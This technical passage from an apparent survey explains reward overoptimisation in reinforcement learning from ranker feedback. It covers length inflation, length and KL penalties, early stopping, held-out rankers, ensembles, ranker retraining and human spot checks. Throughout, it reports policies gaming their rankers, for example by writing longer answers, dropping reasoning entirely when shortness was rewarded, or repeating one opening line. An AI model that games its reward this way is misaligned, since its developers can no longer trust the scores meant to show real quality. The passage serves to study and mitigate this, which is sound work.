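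The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning rankers by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, and rankers trained that way also failed in the earlier study. In both studies, the most successful ranker was the one that worked most like the gold ranker, by copying its reasoning in one and by answering directly in the other. This suggests a policy can score higher with the gold ranker when the ranker it trains against shares the gold ranker's errors, so neither study settles whether reasoning makes a ranker safer to optimise against.

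Results from a second judge support this suspicion. Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best policies in two settings where, based on the gold ratings, the answer-only side should have won about 69% and 82% of the time. The answer-only side won 17 of 40 comparisons in the first setting and 25 of 40 in the second, or 52.5% overall, with a confidence interval from 42% to 63%. There were too few comparisons to show which side was better, but most of the gold advantage didn't carry over to the new judge.

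Smaller studies also find that a more accurate ranker is not always more useful in training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and scientific questions and scored them with gpt-oss-120b, which was not used in training. When gpt-oss-20b was the training ranker, its judgments were less accurate in all four settings if it rated each rubric item from 0 to 10 than if it marked each one true or false. Yet the ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they produced fewer ties. Many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

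*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares policies trained with two 7-billion-parameter pairwise rankers, using four outside judges from different developers instead of one gold ranker. Across the four judges, the policy trained with the new ranker wins by an average margin of 12.9%. It also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for length can't explain its lead. But training lasted only 100 steps, and overoptimisation often appears later.

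### Growth of length

Length bias is the easiest error to follow during training, because a program can measure answer length without a second ranker. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO and a scalar reward model. Its average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

Growth in length alone doesn't prove that the ranker is biased. Policies also write more when a program checks their answers, since longer reasoning can raise the chance of a correct solution. But developers who train with rankers have repeatedly had to limit length. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses could lengthen rapidly when the reward came from pairwise comparisons. NVIDIA added a reward for being shorter than other candidates in the group, plus a conciseness bonus that only high-quality responses could earn. Verbosity fell by 30%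 without a loss of accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same controls with a reasoning ranker that compares all pairs.

These controls need adjustment during training. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), verbosity still increased considerably, so NVIDIA had to strengthen the penalties. Alternating between tighter and looser penalties gave better accuracy than keeping them tight.

A badly designed penalty creates a new target for the policy. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* first rewarded the shortest reasoning, and the policy stopped reasoning altogether. A second design, which penalised both long and short reasoning, cut reasoning length by 60% but lowered the score on the AIME mathematics competition by more than 25 points. The final design penalised only excess length.

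Li and colleagues trace such failures to subtracting the penalty from the reward. A policy can then gain by writing less, whatever happens to quality. With the penalty of 0.003 per word from the earlier example, letter D scored −0.85, so an empty reply with a reward of zero would beat it. They multiply the reward instead:

r′ = r / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ is the candidate's length, ℓ̄ is the group's average and α sets the strength. An empty reply with zero reward still gets zero. Take letters A, B and D with rewards of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 and lengths of 100, 150 and 600 words. With α = 0.1, their new rewards are 0.77, 0.85 and 0.78, so B wins and A, which lacks the date, comes last. With α = 1, A would narrowly beat B, so the strength still matters.

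In the Qwen3-8B test, this method held the average answer to 1,178 tokens. Rewards must never be negative, because dividing a negative reward by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so a bad letter would score better for being longer.

### Drift penalties and early stopping

A drift penalty reduces the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, usually in proportion to the KL divergence. It is meant to keep the outputs close to texts on which the ranker is known to work.

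The evidence that the penalty helps is weak. Gao and colleagues found that it achieved no more than stopping training early. In the experiments with gpt-oss-120b as the gold ranker, the gold score fell at all four penalty strengths tried with the 14B ranker. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, the weakest constraint gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest. That run was short, so the strong constraint may have mainly slowed learning. NVIDIA set the penalty to zero when training *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025).

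One reason for the poor results is that KL divergence counts good and bad changes alike. If letter lengths follow a normal distribution, raising the average by δ standard deviations requires a divergence of only δ²/2. A limit of 1.84, the divergence of best-of-16, would allow the average length to grow by 1.9 standard deviations if the policy changed nothing else. Best-of-16 with the biased ranker above raises it by only 0.44 standard deviations.

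Stopping early is simpler, but the operator has to know when to stop. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports keeping the policy from step 20, although the ranker scored later versions higher. The best stopping point depends on the policy. With a 4B reasoning ranker, Raychev and colleagues' 4B policy peaked around step 320 and their 8B policy around step 130. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence as smaller ones, but a larger policy may reach that divergence in fewer steps.

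### Held-out rankers and ensembles

A held-out ranker can show when to stop training, because a fall in its score while the training reward rises is a clear warning. If its score keeps rising, that is much weaker evidence of improvement, as reading the Llama policy's outputs showed. An operator who saves twenty versions of a policy and keeps the one that the held-out ranker scores highest is also doing best-of-20 selection, which favours versions that the ranker overrates. The final test therefore needs a judge that was not used in training or in choosing the version.

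An ensemble uses several rankers during training and averages their scores. If each has error variance σ² and any two have errors with correlation r, the average of k rankers has error variance

σ² · (r + (1 − r)/k)

With r = 0.5, four rankers reduce the variance to 62.5% of its original value, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. Shared errors remain, such as a common preference for length, and the policy can still learn to exploit them. A more cautious rule uses the lowest score in the panel, so a candidate has to do well with every ranker. Earlier studies cited by Aouad and colleagues found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it. Fein and colleagues add that an ensemble can't single out a known bias and remove it.

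### Updating the ranker

Developers can also retrain the ranker as the policy changes. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) first tried to remove length bias in advance with more varied training data and deliberately difficult examples, but these measures frequently failed once reinforcement learning began. It then monitored the policy during training and recalibrated the ranker whenever the policy began to lengthen its answers without improving them.

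*Reasoning over mathematical objects* supports training a ranker on the outputs it will have to judge. A ranker trained on the policy's own outputs produced better policies than either a ranker trained on other models' outputs or the larger gpt-oss-120b used without further training. The ranker in that study learned from problems with checkable answers. Tenants' letters don't have these, so the new labels would have to come from another source.

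### Human spot checks

People can notice patterns across prompts that a ranker can't detect if it is given outputs for only one prompt at a time. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the policy with the higher gold rating began with the same line, which a person reading ten of them would notice at once.

A small sample is enough to find common faults. If 10% of outputs have an obvious fault, someone who reads 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one example. If only 1% have it, the chance falls to 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 outputs. Readers are also more likely to miss faults that look like strengths, such as an invented repair deadline, so some spot checks need an expert or a source to check against.
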